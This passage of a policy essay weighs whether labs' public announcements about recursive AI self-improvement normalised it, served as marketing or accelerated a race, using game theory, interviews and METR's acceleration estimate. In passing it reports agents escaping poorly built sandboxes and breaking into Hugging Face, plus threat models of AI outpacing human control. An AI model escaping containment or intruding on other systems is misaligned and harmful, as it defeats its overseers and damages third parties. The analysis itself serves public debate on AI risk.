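$$\frac{p\,q_1}{p\,q_1+(1-p)\,q_0}.$$

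Suppose $p$, the observer's initial probability that the work is acceptable, is 0.3 (all these numbers are invented). A careless company would go ahead nine times in ten whether the work was acceptable or reckless, so seeing it go ahead leaves the observer's estimate at 30%. A careful company might also go ahead nine times in ten if the work were acceptable, but only twice in ten if it were reckless, so seeing it go ahead raises the estimate to about 66%.

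The effect shrinks if the careful company admits it is acting under pressure. An observer who learns that it would have gone ahead anyway, because its rivals were doing so, should raise $q_0$ towards $q_1$ and return to near 30%. Pachocki's remark about staying at the frontier was almost exactly this admission. Anyone who read it has little reason to infer that the work is fine, but people who saw only a headline about OpenAI's "research intern" might well do so.

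It is also unclear how strong the old norm was. A group of scientists had declared in Beijing that no AI system should "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". But people at the labs still approve what their systems do, so the present work arguably complies. OpenAI published its plan to automate alignment research in July 2023, with little sign that it was breaking a taboo. The norm may have been more a reluctance to name the goal than a rule against pursuing it.

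A critic could show that the announcements normalised RSI by finding labs that started work on it after a respected lab did and gave that lab's example as a reason. Some evidence supports this. *RSI Is the New AGI* reported in June 2026 that companies and engineers were taking advantage of the subject's "sudden high profile" after Anthropic's post. OpenAI wrote that it also saw early signs of RSI, and Sakana AI opened an RSI Lab. However, both companies seem to have adopted Anthropic's label for something they were already doing. OpenAI's Sam Altman had described "larval" RSI a year before, and Sakana had already helped build the Darwin Gödel Machine.

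Another sign would be that people who pursue RSI lose less standing among their peers. The evidence is mixed. More than 1,000 people publicly condemned Anthropic in November, so the norm has not disappeared. But few of the listed signatories work at a frontier lab, and the norm matters most among the engineers who could do the work. In September, Pachocki and Clark had co-written *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two eminent scientists who have warned about AI. A critic could say that this lends respectability to people who are building RSI. But it also meant that two senior lab figures put their names to a paper about the danger.

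### What 25 researchers thought beforehand

The most direct test would be to ask researchers, before and after the announcements, whether it is acceptable to work on RSI. Nobody appears to have done this, but Field's interviews with 25 researchers are close to a "before" measurement. They took place in August and September 2025, a few weeks before OpenAI announced its dates, and *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) gives a fuller account of them.

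Of the 182 people invited, 25 agreed to take part. Seven were found through a search for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through workshops at two large machine-learning conferences, and ten through recommendations and contacts from an AI safety training programme. Of all 25, seven worked at frontier labs, four used to, nine were academics, and the rest worked at other companies or nonprofits.

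Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would amplify every other risk. In 17 interviews, people worried that AI would develop faster than anyone could understand or control it. Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could achieve RSI.

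The sample was not meant to represent the field, and 80% would be a poor estimate of what AI researchers in general believe. Many of the interviewees had published on the subject or been recommended as having thought deeply about it. One PhD student told the interviewers that most AI researchers don't even think about the problem. Krueger signed the statement against Anthropic a year later, so he is not a neutral party, although the study quotes sceptics at length.

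The participants split on whether governments or developers should set red lines, meaning limits that trigger a big response if crossed. A precise limit, such as a score on a test, is easy to check but may have little to do with the danger. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger better, but nobody knows how to measure it. A researcher at a frontier lab said it would be "a nightmare" to verify that companies were complying. Another participant worried that limits would block useful work if set too early and be useless if set too late. Almost all of them favoured more transparency, such as compulsory reports on how much AI research the labs had automated, though only five clearly preferred it to fixed limits.

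If researchers cannot agree where the line is, a company can cross it without anyone being able to say when. The norm would then weaken in many small steps, and it would be hard to blame any one announcement.

By 2025, researchers at the labs were already discussing RSI with their leaders, so the subject was respectable there. In academia, one participant said, a person who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". If the announcements made the subject more acceptable, the effect should therefore be largest in universities. One of the main machine-learning conferences scheduled a workshop on RSI for 2026, which suggests that academic attitudes are changing. But part of that change is good for safety, because scientists are less likely to study how to prevent an intelligence explosion if they fear ridicule for mentioning one.

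### Would silence have been better?

Aguirre's objection would be the same if Anthropic had never mentioned RSI. He fears systems that people cannot monitor or control, and developing them in secret would not make them safer. Soares also objects to building such systems, and if anything he wants the labs to speak more plainly. Writing as So8res (2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, he complained that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, changed the subject when a September interviewer asked whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans.

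Defenders of openness reply that if the labs had kept quiet, they would have continued the same programme in secret. The leaked 2023 pitch supports this, since it shows Anthropic telling investors about AI that teaches itself three years before it published its figures on automation. The interview study by Field and colleagues supports it too. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to keep models that can do AI research internal, and only a fifth expected a public release. The study's summary gives a higher figure of 17 in 25, which perhaps includes some people with mixed views. Secrecy would also have deprived the November signatories of much of the material they used.

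The critics answer that the labs could have chosen not to build, and that this was the alternative they had in mind, rather than silence. Soares admits he isn't sure whether it is moral to build something that threatens everyone's life if you think you would do it more safely than your competitors. But he is confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater responsibility to do everything possible to change the circumstances.

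That is a good reason to condemn the pursuit, but it does not show that the announcements did harm, since a lab that had decided to go ahead could only choose how much to tell people. To show that the announcements did harm, the critics need at least one of the four claims about speaking, and their evidence on normalisation is thin so far.

### Anthropic's answer: a race to the top

Anthropic argues in its defence that a careful company at the frontier makes the whole industry safer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this the "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and competition for staff and customers then pushes the others to copy it. He insists that the term does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

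Amodei's main example is recruitment. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few candidates have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

Amodei also concedes the main difficulty. The approach works better if Anthropic is ahead, because it can then pull others up with more force, but being ahead also accelerates the field. A forum commenter made a similar point about Anthropic's June post, and a little algebra shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is $b$ if a rival reaches superintelligence first and $a$ if Anthropic does, and that by taking part Anthropic has a chance $s$ of being first. Its good example lowers the risk from rivals by $u$, while its participation raises everyone's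 risk by $d$, because the field moves faster or the goal looks more respectable. Taking part makes the world safer only if

$$s\,(b-a)+(1-s)\,u>d.$$

If a rival's superintelligence carries a 20% risk and Anthropic's 10%, Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of being first, and its example lowers its rivals' risk by three points, then Anthropic's participation reduces the overall risk by about 5.3 percentage points, before subtracting the harm it does by joining in. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. But the calculation shows that Anthropic has to be careful enough to outweigh that harm, which may take more than being safer than its competitors.

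The evidence on $u$ is modest but comes partly from critics. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, calls the strategy "deeply flawed" and expects Anthropic to end up less than a month ahead, too little time to do much extra alignment research, but grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, wrote that a company can be the best available and still be "insufficient to meet the moment". He thinks Anthropic looks good if the problems are hard but within reach of its methods, and that things look grim for everyone if the problems are much harder than that.

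Amodei and Aguirre are closer on policy than the November exchange might suggest. Amodei now wants a law with "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", and Aguirre wants a law that makes every company stop. They differ on what Anthropic should do in the meantime. Aguirre thinks it should stop first, then campaign for the law. Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks it is infeasible, would risk letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and would delay great benefits. He also believes people can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

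Pointing to good safety practices does not answer the charge of normalisation. When Jacob Coxon resigned in September and accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, a spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* (2026). That may well be true, but critics worry that people will conclude from those safeguards that the goal must be acceptable.

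Both arguments also assume that companies copy one they respect. If rivals adopt Anthropic's safety practices because of its standing, they might adopt its goals for the same reason, and Amodei would need to explain why they would copy only the good parts. Critics who think Anthropic's example is powerful enough to make RSI respectable should also expect it to spread better safety practices. Anthropic's disclosures could have both effects. In September it published figures on how much of its research Claude leads, and Fortune reported that it encouraged its competitors to do the same. A rival that did so would give the public more information, but it would also have Anthropic's figures to try to beat.

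## The case that the announcements were mostly marketing

Anthropic's accusers and defenders agree that recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a serious prospect. Others saw the labs' announcements as advertising or lobbying. If that view is right, the labs neither gave an honest warning nor really increased the danger, and much of the argument over openness is irrelevant.

Critics suspected marketing before OpenAI set its target dates. Fortune (2025) reported that some readers accused Altman of "shameless hype" after he wrote about "larval" self-improvement in June 2025. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the field's name began as a marketing term, which John McCarthy and three colleagues chose in 1955 to appeal to a funder. Their list of things to work on already included "self-improvement" by machines.

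### What the sceptics said

Anthropic's post of June 2026 set off many of the complaints. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote on Bluesky that the big AI companies were all jumping on the RSI "hype train". In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he did not think Anthropic genuinely wanted to slow down. He had read Amodei's essays and concluded that Amodei wanted to go "full speed ahead". He was also not alarmed by data showing that AI was writing more code, which he thought showed only that the tools were helpful.

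The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the post a "bait and switch", according to the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message*. He thought Anthropic had advertised a system that improves itself but had shown faster coding under human direction.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, doubts the whole approach. In April 2026 he said that language models "fool us into thinking they are smart" because they handle language well (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). In October he said he had "zero concerns" about the summer's incidents with rogue agents.

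In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, made a different accusation. He claimed that Anthropic was pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they serve its own interests.

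"Hype" covers three accusations here: that the labs exaggerate what AI can do, that they speak for commercial reasons, and that they draw attention away from the harm AI does now. None of these implies the others. Suppose a company that sells flood barriers warns a town that its river is about to flood. The company wants to sell barriers, but the river may still be rising, and the town can measure it. Even if the river is rising, the town might do more good by repairing a bridge that is already unsafe.

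In *The men building AI want us to fear it. We should*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) similarly thought that the AI executives calling for a slowdown might have self-serving motives, but that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

### Did the labs exaggerate?

Marcus was right that Anthropic's June data did not show a system building its successor, though Anthropic had said the same in the post. Tom's Hardware added two good objections, that nobody outside Anthropic had audited the figures and that the company had not separated the effect of AI's help from the effects of more computing power, more data and human-led research.

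In its November assessment, METR, an outside evaluator with access to internal data, largely answered both objections by attributing most of a rough doubling in Anthropic's pace to help from AI. Giansiracusa had said in June that things might or might not speed up. They did, so his doubt about the pace has not held up well.

Some of the sceptics' other evidence was already old by June. Tom's Hardware cited a METR experiment in which the best AI agents beat human experts when both had two hours, but the humans scored roughly twice as high as the top agent when given 32 hours. Those agents ran on models from 2024. If the length of task that AI could manage had since doubled every seven months, the slower of METR's published rates, it would have grown more than sixfold by the time the article appeared.

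LeCun's account of the summer's incidents has a similar weakness. In an interview for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he blamed OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face on "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed-off environments in which labs run their agents. That may explain how the agents got out, but not how systems that merely seem smart could then break into another company's platform.

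Sacks argued in August 2025 that predictions of a rapid take-off "were wrong". New Savanna's *David Sacks on the current state of AI* (2025) reproduces his reasoning that the leading models had similar scores and kept overtaking each other, whereas a lab with a self-improving model would have left the rest behind. This was decent evidence that no single lab had pulled far ahead. But if several labs automated their research at once, they could all speed up and still keep overtaking each other.

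The best surviving objection is that AI has got better mainly at work that a program can check. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) starts from a training method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of text that led to a correct answer. This works very well for code and mathematics, but no program can check whether a research question was worth asking.

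Anthropic's figures fit this explanation. The company asked each new model to make some training code run faster, a task that can be scored by timing the code. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the original speed by April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

For open-ended work, Salvaggio cites an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI agents the questions from unpublished papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference, but not the papers themselves. They left the agents to design and run their own studies, then asked the human authors to grade the results. The agents did badly. They made poor use of feedback and kept going after an approach had plainly failed.

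That experiment predates METR's assessment by several months, so newer models may do better. It is also stronger evidence against full RSI than against acceleration. A lab can move much faster if AI does the checkable parts of the work while people keep choosing the questions, which is the future Anthropic thought most likely.

A shortage of chips might also prevent runaway self-improvement. If research needs ideas and experiments in fairly fixed proportions, a million automated researchers would mostly be waiting for the same computers. The research group Epoch AI thinks acceleration through software alone would stall in that case. Tom Davidson of Forethought, another research organisation, thinks the shortage might not slow progress until late in an intelligence explosion. The data from 2026 don't settle this, because the labs were adding computing power while they automated research.

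### What a self-interested warning is worth

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School researcher who studies the use of AI, recommended Anthropic's June post and said it contained "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs". To Vima, a Greek newspaper that ran the Wall Street Journal's report, quotes him and also reports a suspicion that Anthropic restricted its Mythos model partly to show off its power. The post and the restriction both came shortly before Anthropic's share offering, so a commercial motive is easy to believe.

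Although LeCun is criticising the executives, his remarks weaken the marketing theory. He told Forlini that executives who say AI could kill everyone were running "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", and he called Amodei "deluded", which implies that Amodei believes what he says. The warnings could still be marketing if the labs are addressing investors, who may find a frightening product impressive. But marketing does not easily explain why Jacob Coxon, who had nothing to sell, resigned from Anthropic over the danger.

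A better test is whether the companies will pay to act on their warnings. Let $c$ be what a company expects a precaution to cost, and $b$ what it expects to gain from looking responsible. A company that cares only about its image takes the precaution when $b > c$. One that also puts a value $d$ on the danger it averts takes it when

$$b + d > c.$$

Both companies will take a precaution that pays for itself. They behave differently only when a precaution's cost, $c$, is larger than its financial benefit to the company, $b$, so we can learn about their motives only from precautions that lose money.

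The marketing view predicts that the labs will not act on what they said. Anthropic did ease off a little on 30 November, though Tom's Hardware had thought it "beyond obvious" that no lab so far along ever would, "let alone Anthropic". Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that the delay would last at least six weeks and that Amodei said no particular incident had prompted it. He called a delay of that length "very substantial", and the company moved more than 100 staff to safety work, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

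So the unqualified prediction failed, but the delay is poor evidence about motive. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, so the precaution may have paid for itself. Anthropic could not have been sure of that beforehand, and a company that sincerely feared the danger would take cheap precautions too. Giving up revenue that a rival then collected would be stronger evidence about the company's motive.

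### The regulatory-capture charge

Regulatory capture works because large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones. Suppose testing rules cost each developer $10 million a year (an invented figure). Anthropic's annualized revenue was heading for $50 billion in June 2026, and at that rate it would spend 0.02% of its revenue on testing, while a start-up with $10 million in annual revenue would spend all of its revenue.

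LeCun made a version of this charge in late 2025, while still at Meta. Anthropic had reported a cyberattack that AI carried out with almost no human oversight, and a US senator responded by calling for tougher regulation. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, he said companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to win rules that would hurt open models, which anyone can download and run. Sacks later warned that the same agenda could lead to a ban on such models.

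Anthropic rejects all of this criticism. Its co-founder Jack Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

The rules Amodei proposed in November 2026 only partly fit the charge. Compulsory testing by government or licensed assessors would burden small developers more, as the charge implies. He also wants to block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. That rule would affect the most advanced companies first, including Anthropic, although a company with a large safety team would find it easier to satisfy.

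By September, Sacks was telling the labs to slow down without asking for anything in return. He argued that if they did not want superintelligence, they could simply agree among themselves not to build it (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He objected to exempting them from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and preferred to let people sue over harmful products. This advice is harder to follow than it sounds, because an agreement between competitors to hold back products could violate antitrust law. Economists dislike cartels because they restrict output. People who fear a race to superintelligence want someone to restrict it, though they might reasonably not want the companies to decide the terms.

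The critics have financial stakes too. LeCun was raising $1 billion for a company with a rival approach to AI, according to *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026), and Sacks invests in technology companies. If a financial stake were enough to refute Amodei's claims, it would refute theirs too. Sacks could be right about the lobbying and wrong about the technology, since a real danger would also be a good pretext for a self-serving law.

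### Present harms

Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who is suing several AI companies over copyright, thinks the public is imagining the wrong catastrophe. In *Big AI to humanity* (2026), he calls this the "Skynet fallacy", after the murderous computer in the Terminator films. He accepts that AI systems might break out of their containers, and notes that they already have, but he objects that science-fiction scenarios give people an outlet for their fear without suggesting any realistic change in policy.

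This case looked stronger in September than it did two months later. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that by 20 November, California had proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside the labs, and a bill in Congress had gained a category for catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement. These were only proposals, but they were specific.

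To show that RSI had crowded out work on present harms, a critic would need to find such work that stopped or shrank because of it. Butterick's own post contains evidence against this. He counted 142 copyright suits against AI companies in the United States, and journalists were asking him about copyright and human extinction within days of each other.

Dismissing AI as hype can also distract people, because those who think it doesn't work have little reason to argue about who should control it. In February, Kagan-Kans (2026) complained in *The left is missing out on AI* that the political left had largely refused to engage seriously with the technology and was leaving the debate to the right.

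### Fast AI and slow institutions

One can doubt the labs' story about the future without thinking they exaggerate the technology. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change.

Kapoor and his colleagues sort opinions about AI by whether people take seriously its power to transform society, and whether they take seriously the obstacles that slow its effects. Many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics see the power and ignore the obstacles. Those critics concentrate on slowing the technology down. Others see the obstacles and want to keep existing institutions as they are. Kapoor and his colleagues take both seriously and want to reform the institutions.

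Kapoor and his colleagues use medicine as an example. Even if AI made drug discovery instantaneous, clinical trials would still take years. Trials are therefore the bottleneck, but Kapoor and his colleagues also want to ask how testing could become faster without becoming less safe.

On this view, people can learn something about AI research from OpenAI's target of March 2028, but very little about when a hospital or a court will have to change. Advance notice is still valuable, perhaps more so, because slow institutions need a long time to prepare. But a lab undoes some of that good if it also tells people that superintelligence will remove every obstacle, since nobody would bother to reform an institution they expected to become irrelevant soon.

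Kapoor and his colleagues also want better evidence than the labs usually provide. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks, which most measures of progress towards RSI use, and its performance on open-ended ones. Their main evidence so far is the same summer experiment that Salvaggio cites, so the two articles aren't independent support. They plan to repeat such tests regularly with better models, which could give an early warning that doesn't depend on what a lab chooses to announce.

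The argument is weakest for dangers that don't depend on institutions adopting AI. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any institution adopting them first, and a system that escaped its developers' control would not need anyone's approval to cause harm. Kapoor and his colleagues answer that society should become more resilient, with defences that still work when a model is badly aligned or in the wrong hands. But those defences also depend on institutions that change slowly, so the faster AI research goes, the less time there is to build them.

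## Whether the announcements sped up the race

Critics think the labs' announcements brought the danger closer, because each lab that named RSI as its goal gave the others a reason to hurry. This matters if defences take years to build. The critics are right only if at least one lab did something it would not have done if its rivals had worked on RSI quietly.

### How an announcement could change a rival's choice

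Imagine two labs that each have to decide whether to race towards RSI or wait until they know how to do it safely. The table shows how well one lab does for each combination of choices, in invented units.

| | The rival waits | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The lab waits** | 3 | 0 |
| **The lab races** | 2 | 1 |

The lab does best if both wait and worst if it waits alone, so its choice depends on what it expects the rival to do. If $p$ is the chance that the rival races, then on average

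$$\text{waiting} = 3(1-p), \qquad \text{racing} = 2(1-p) + p = 2-p,$$

and waiting is better only when $p$ is below one half. Suppose the lab puts $p$ at 0.3. Waiting is worth 2.1 and racing 1.7, so it waits. Then the rival announces a date for its automated researcher, and the lab raises $p$ to 0.6. Waiting is now worth 1.2 and racing 1.4, so it races, although the technology is no nearer and no safer than it was the day before.

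In this game, the announcement also hurts the lab that made it. A lab that races gets 2 if the other waits but only 1 if the other races too, so a lab that plans to race should keep quiet. OpenAI published its dates anyway. It may have assumed its competitors were already racing, or hoped to gain in some other way, such as by attracting recruits. Altman may also have meant what he wrote about the public's need to know.

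Announcements can also lower $p$. Anthropic offered to pause if the other leading developers verifiably did so, and a rival that believed this might switch back from racing to waiting. But a lab that secretly meant to race would also want its rival to wait, and could make the same promise, so it matters a great deal that any pause can be verified.

If the payoff for racing alone rises from 2 to 4, perhaps because the first lab to reach RSI gets a lead that nobody can close, racing is worth $4-3p$, which is always one more than waiting is worth. The lab then races whatever it believes about its rival, so an announcement doesn't change its decision. Both labs race and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both waited.

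Game theorists call this version a Prisoner's Dilemma. The original version is a Stag Hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. People who say the labs would have raced anyway usually assume a Prisoner's Dilemma, while people who say the labs frightened each other into racing assume a Stag Hunt. The two groups could therefore disagree about whether the labs' statements did harm even if they agreed about what the labs said.

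### Conitzer's flammable house

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) uses the size of the danger to try to work out which game the labs are in. He gives a lab a benefit of 1 for starting RSI and assumes that each project does expected damage $r$ to both labs, whoever runs it.

If the damage adds up, two projects cause $2r$ of damage. Starting RSI then changes a lab's result by $1-r$ whatever the other lab does, so each lab does better by starting if $r$ is below 1. But each lab also bears the damage from the other's project, so if $r$ is above one half, both are worse off when both start than when neither does. At $r = 3/4$, for example, each lab gets $-1/2$ if both start and 0 if neither does.

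Conitzer then tried the opposite assumption, that RSI is either disastrous whoever does it or harmless whoever does it, so a second project adds no danger. A lab that fears RSI enough would then hold off if its rival did. But if the rival starts, the lab might as well start too, since any disaster would happen anyway and it can at least get the benefits.

The table gives the result for three levels of risk. Conitzer works through four of the six cases, and the other two follow from his formulas.

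| Damage per project | Two projects do twice the damage | A second project adds no damage |
|---|---|---|
| $r = 1/4$ | Both start, and both gain | Both start, and both gain |
| $r = 3/4$ | Both start, and both lose (Prisoner's Dilemma) | Both start, and both gain |
| $r = 3/2$ | Neither starts | Each does what it expects the other to do (Stag Hunt) |

An announcement can change a lab's decision only in the Stag Hunt. There, starting gives the lab $1-r$ for certain, and waiting gives it $-rp$ on average, so it waits as long as

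$$p < 1 - \frac{1}{r}.$$

At $r = 3/2$, the lab stops waiting once it thinks there is a one-in-three chance that its rival will start. At $r = 10$, it waits until it is 90% sure. Announcements are therefore most dangerous among labs that think RSI is only slightly too risky, because a lab that expected a catastrophe would have to be much surer that its rival would start.

Conitzer thinks the right model is probably somewhere between his two extremes, but he finds that the Stag Hunt resembles an argument people actually give for starting RSI. He illustrates it with two neighbours who like candles and share a duplex that may be extremely flammable. If it is, one candle will burn down the whole building, so a neighbour who expects the other to light candles gains nothing by sitting in the dark. Conitzer thinks it would be crazy for both to end up lighting candles, and the best explanation he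 can find is habit, as the neighbours had always lit tiny candles without harm until one day the shop had only very large ones.

If Conitzer is right about habit, the announcements did less to speed up the race, because the labs had watched each other push ahead for years and would have expected more of the same. An announcement might even help, since somebody has to point out that the risks are now much larger. But OpenAI gave this warning while pursuing recursive self-improvement itself.

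The labs also have to choose without knowing $r$. In October 2026 Conitzer attended an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, where his working group had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with RSI. The suggestions ranged from fixing cybersecurity weaknesses to making sure the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. He concluded that the members had quite different outcomes in mind.

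If safety specialists differ that much, the labs may disagree about which game they are playing. A lab that puts $r$ at 1/4 will start whatever anyone else does. When it announces this, a more worried lab that puts $r$ at 3/2 may decide that it has nothing to lose by starting too. The most optimistic lab would then have set the pace for everyone by making its announcement.

### Who declared the goal, and when

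OpenAI and Anthropic were both interested in something like recursive self-improvement about two years before OpenAI set dates for it. OpenAI published its plan for an automated alignment researcher in July 2023, and that same year Anthropic was privately telling investors about AI that teaches itself. This timing gives some idea of what the labs believed about each other before the announcements.

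The essay *The Gentle Singularity; the Fast Takeoff* argues that OpenAI set out to automate its own research around March 2025, a few weeks after Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. The evidence is circumstantial. In April OpenAI added self-improvement to the dangers it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, and on 16 May it released its own coding agent, Codex. If the essay is right, OpenAI was reacting to a competitor's product and had started before Altman made his remark about "larval" self-improvement.

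Meta's letter on superintelligence followed in July 2025 and OpenAI's dates in October. Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* in June 2026, more than seven months later, which is slow for a panicked reply. By then Anthropic's main competitors had little to learn from it. Hassabis had said in May that all the leading labs were "quite focused" on RSI, so he must already have put $p$ close to 1. OpenAI's dates may have contributed to his view, but he would also have seen his rivals' coding agents and interviewed some of their former employees.

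This does not rule out that the announcements sped up the race, because a lab could respond to one by working faster without saying so. To show that this happened, a critic would need evidence such as a budget or hiring plan that changed after an announcement, along with someone inside the lab who gave the announcement as the reason. Nobody appears to have produced such evidence.

### How OpenAI chooses what to work on

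*An Alien Mind*, in which Pachocki explained how OpenAI sets its research priorities, is the closest thing to testimony from inside a lab. He compared the focus on RSI, which he called "the only way to remain at the frontier", to a decision OpenAI made around 2017. OpenAI had seen steady returns from scaling up several projects, including robotics and an early language model, so it sought much more computing power than it had planned to use and concentrated on a few lines of research that would keep improving with more of it. It believed then, too, that this was the only way to be at the frontier and to influence how AGI affected the world.

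OpenAI was reasoning this way about eight years before it announced any dates. The reasoning also depends on what competitors build, since a rival with better automated researchers would overtake OpenAI whether or not the rival talked about its work.

Competition seems to affect what OpenAI leaves undone. Pachocki said the company had put extra work on mathematics behind more urgent research on RSI and alignment. Some of that urgency is about safety, so it shouldn't all be attributed to the race. But OpenAI could have chosen different priorities, since it stressed in September that people still set them, as Fortune reported.

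Pachocki also gave rivals fairly good reason to think he sees OpenAI as being in a Prisoner's Dilemma rather than a Stag Hunt. His doubts about a collective speed-up rule out games in which both labs start and both gain. He hopes for voluntary slowdowns, but he also wants compulsory safety standards that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. Labs in a Stag Hunt need only convince each other that they will wait, whereas labs in a Prisoner's Dilemma would break that promise unless someone enforced it.

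A competitor who read the essay would have learned that OpenAI was going to keep racing for now, which might encourage the competitor to race too. The competitor would also have learned that OpenAI's chief scientist would prefer that nobody had to race, which might encourage it to contact OpenAI about slowing down.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI development has sped up comes from the outside evaluator METR. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that METR neither requested nor received access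 to unreleased models.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR could put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones by using the day most Anthropic employees got access to each model. Mowshowitz pointed out that the newer internal models make it hard to maintain that progress jumped once, when Mythos arrived, and otherwise kept the same pace, though someone who looked only at the public models could argue this.

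METR found that scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then. Anthropic had made roughly as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

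The figure also dropped to 1.4 when METR included every developer's models. METR suggested that either the index had underrated Anthropic's earlier models or other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Most of the team settled on about twice the old pace for well-specified tasks, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, the pace was 1.9 times the old one, and AI accounted for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but it thought causes other than AI had mattered a good deal in late 2025. In interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more of them. But another thought hiring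 was probably the biggest factor.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, argued that a doubling of progress requires much more than a doubling of research labour. Her reasoning, in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that better algorithms are only one source of better models, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Algorithms in turn come from labour $L$ and from computing power for experiments $C$. If the two matter equally,

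$$\text{speed of research} = \sqrt{L \times C},$$

and with $C$ fixed, a lab needs between four and nine times the labour. Cotra raised this to about ten, because the easy ideas run out sooner when everyone works faster. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about 12 times faster, which fits surprisingly well, though METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

Kwa (2026) had made a more cautious estimate in July. Taking Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code at face value, he calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of his METR colleagues disagreed with his note.

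Readers can't check METR's central judgement, that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but said the details were commercially sensitive. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also called off a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

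I trust "faster" more than "twice as fast", and the 80% least. Even METR's lowest alternative estimate is above 1, which still means "faster", while the 80% rests on judgement and on evidence that outsiders can't see.

### Building without announcing

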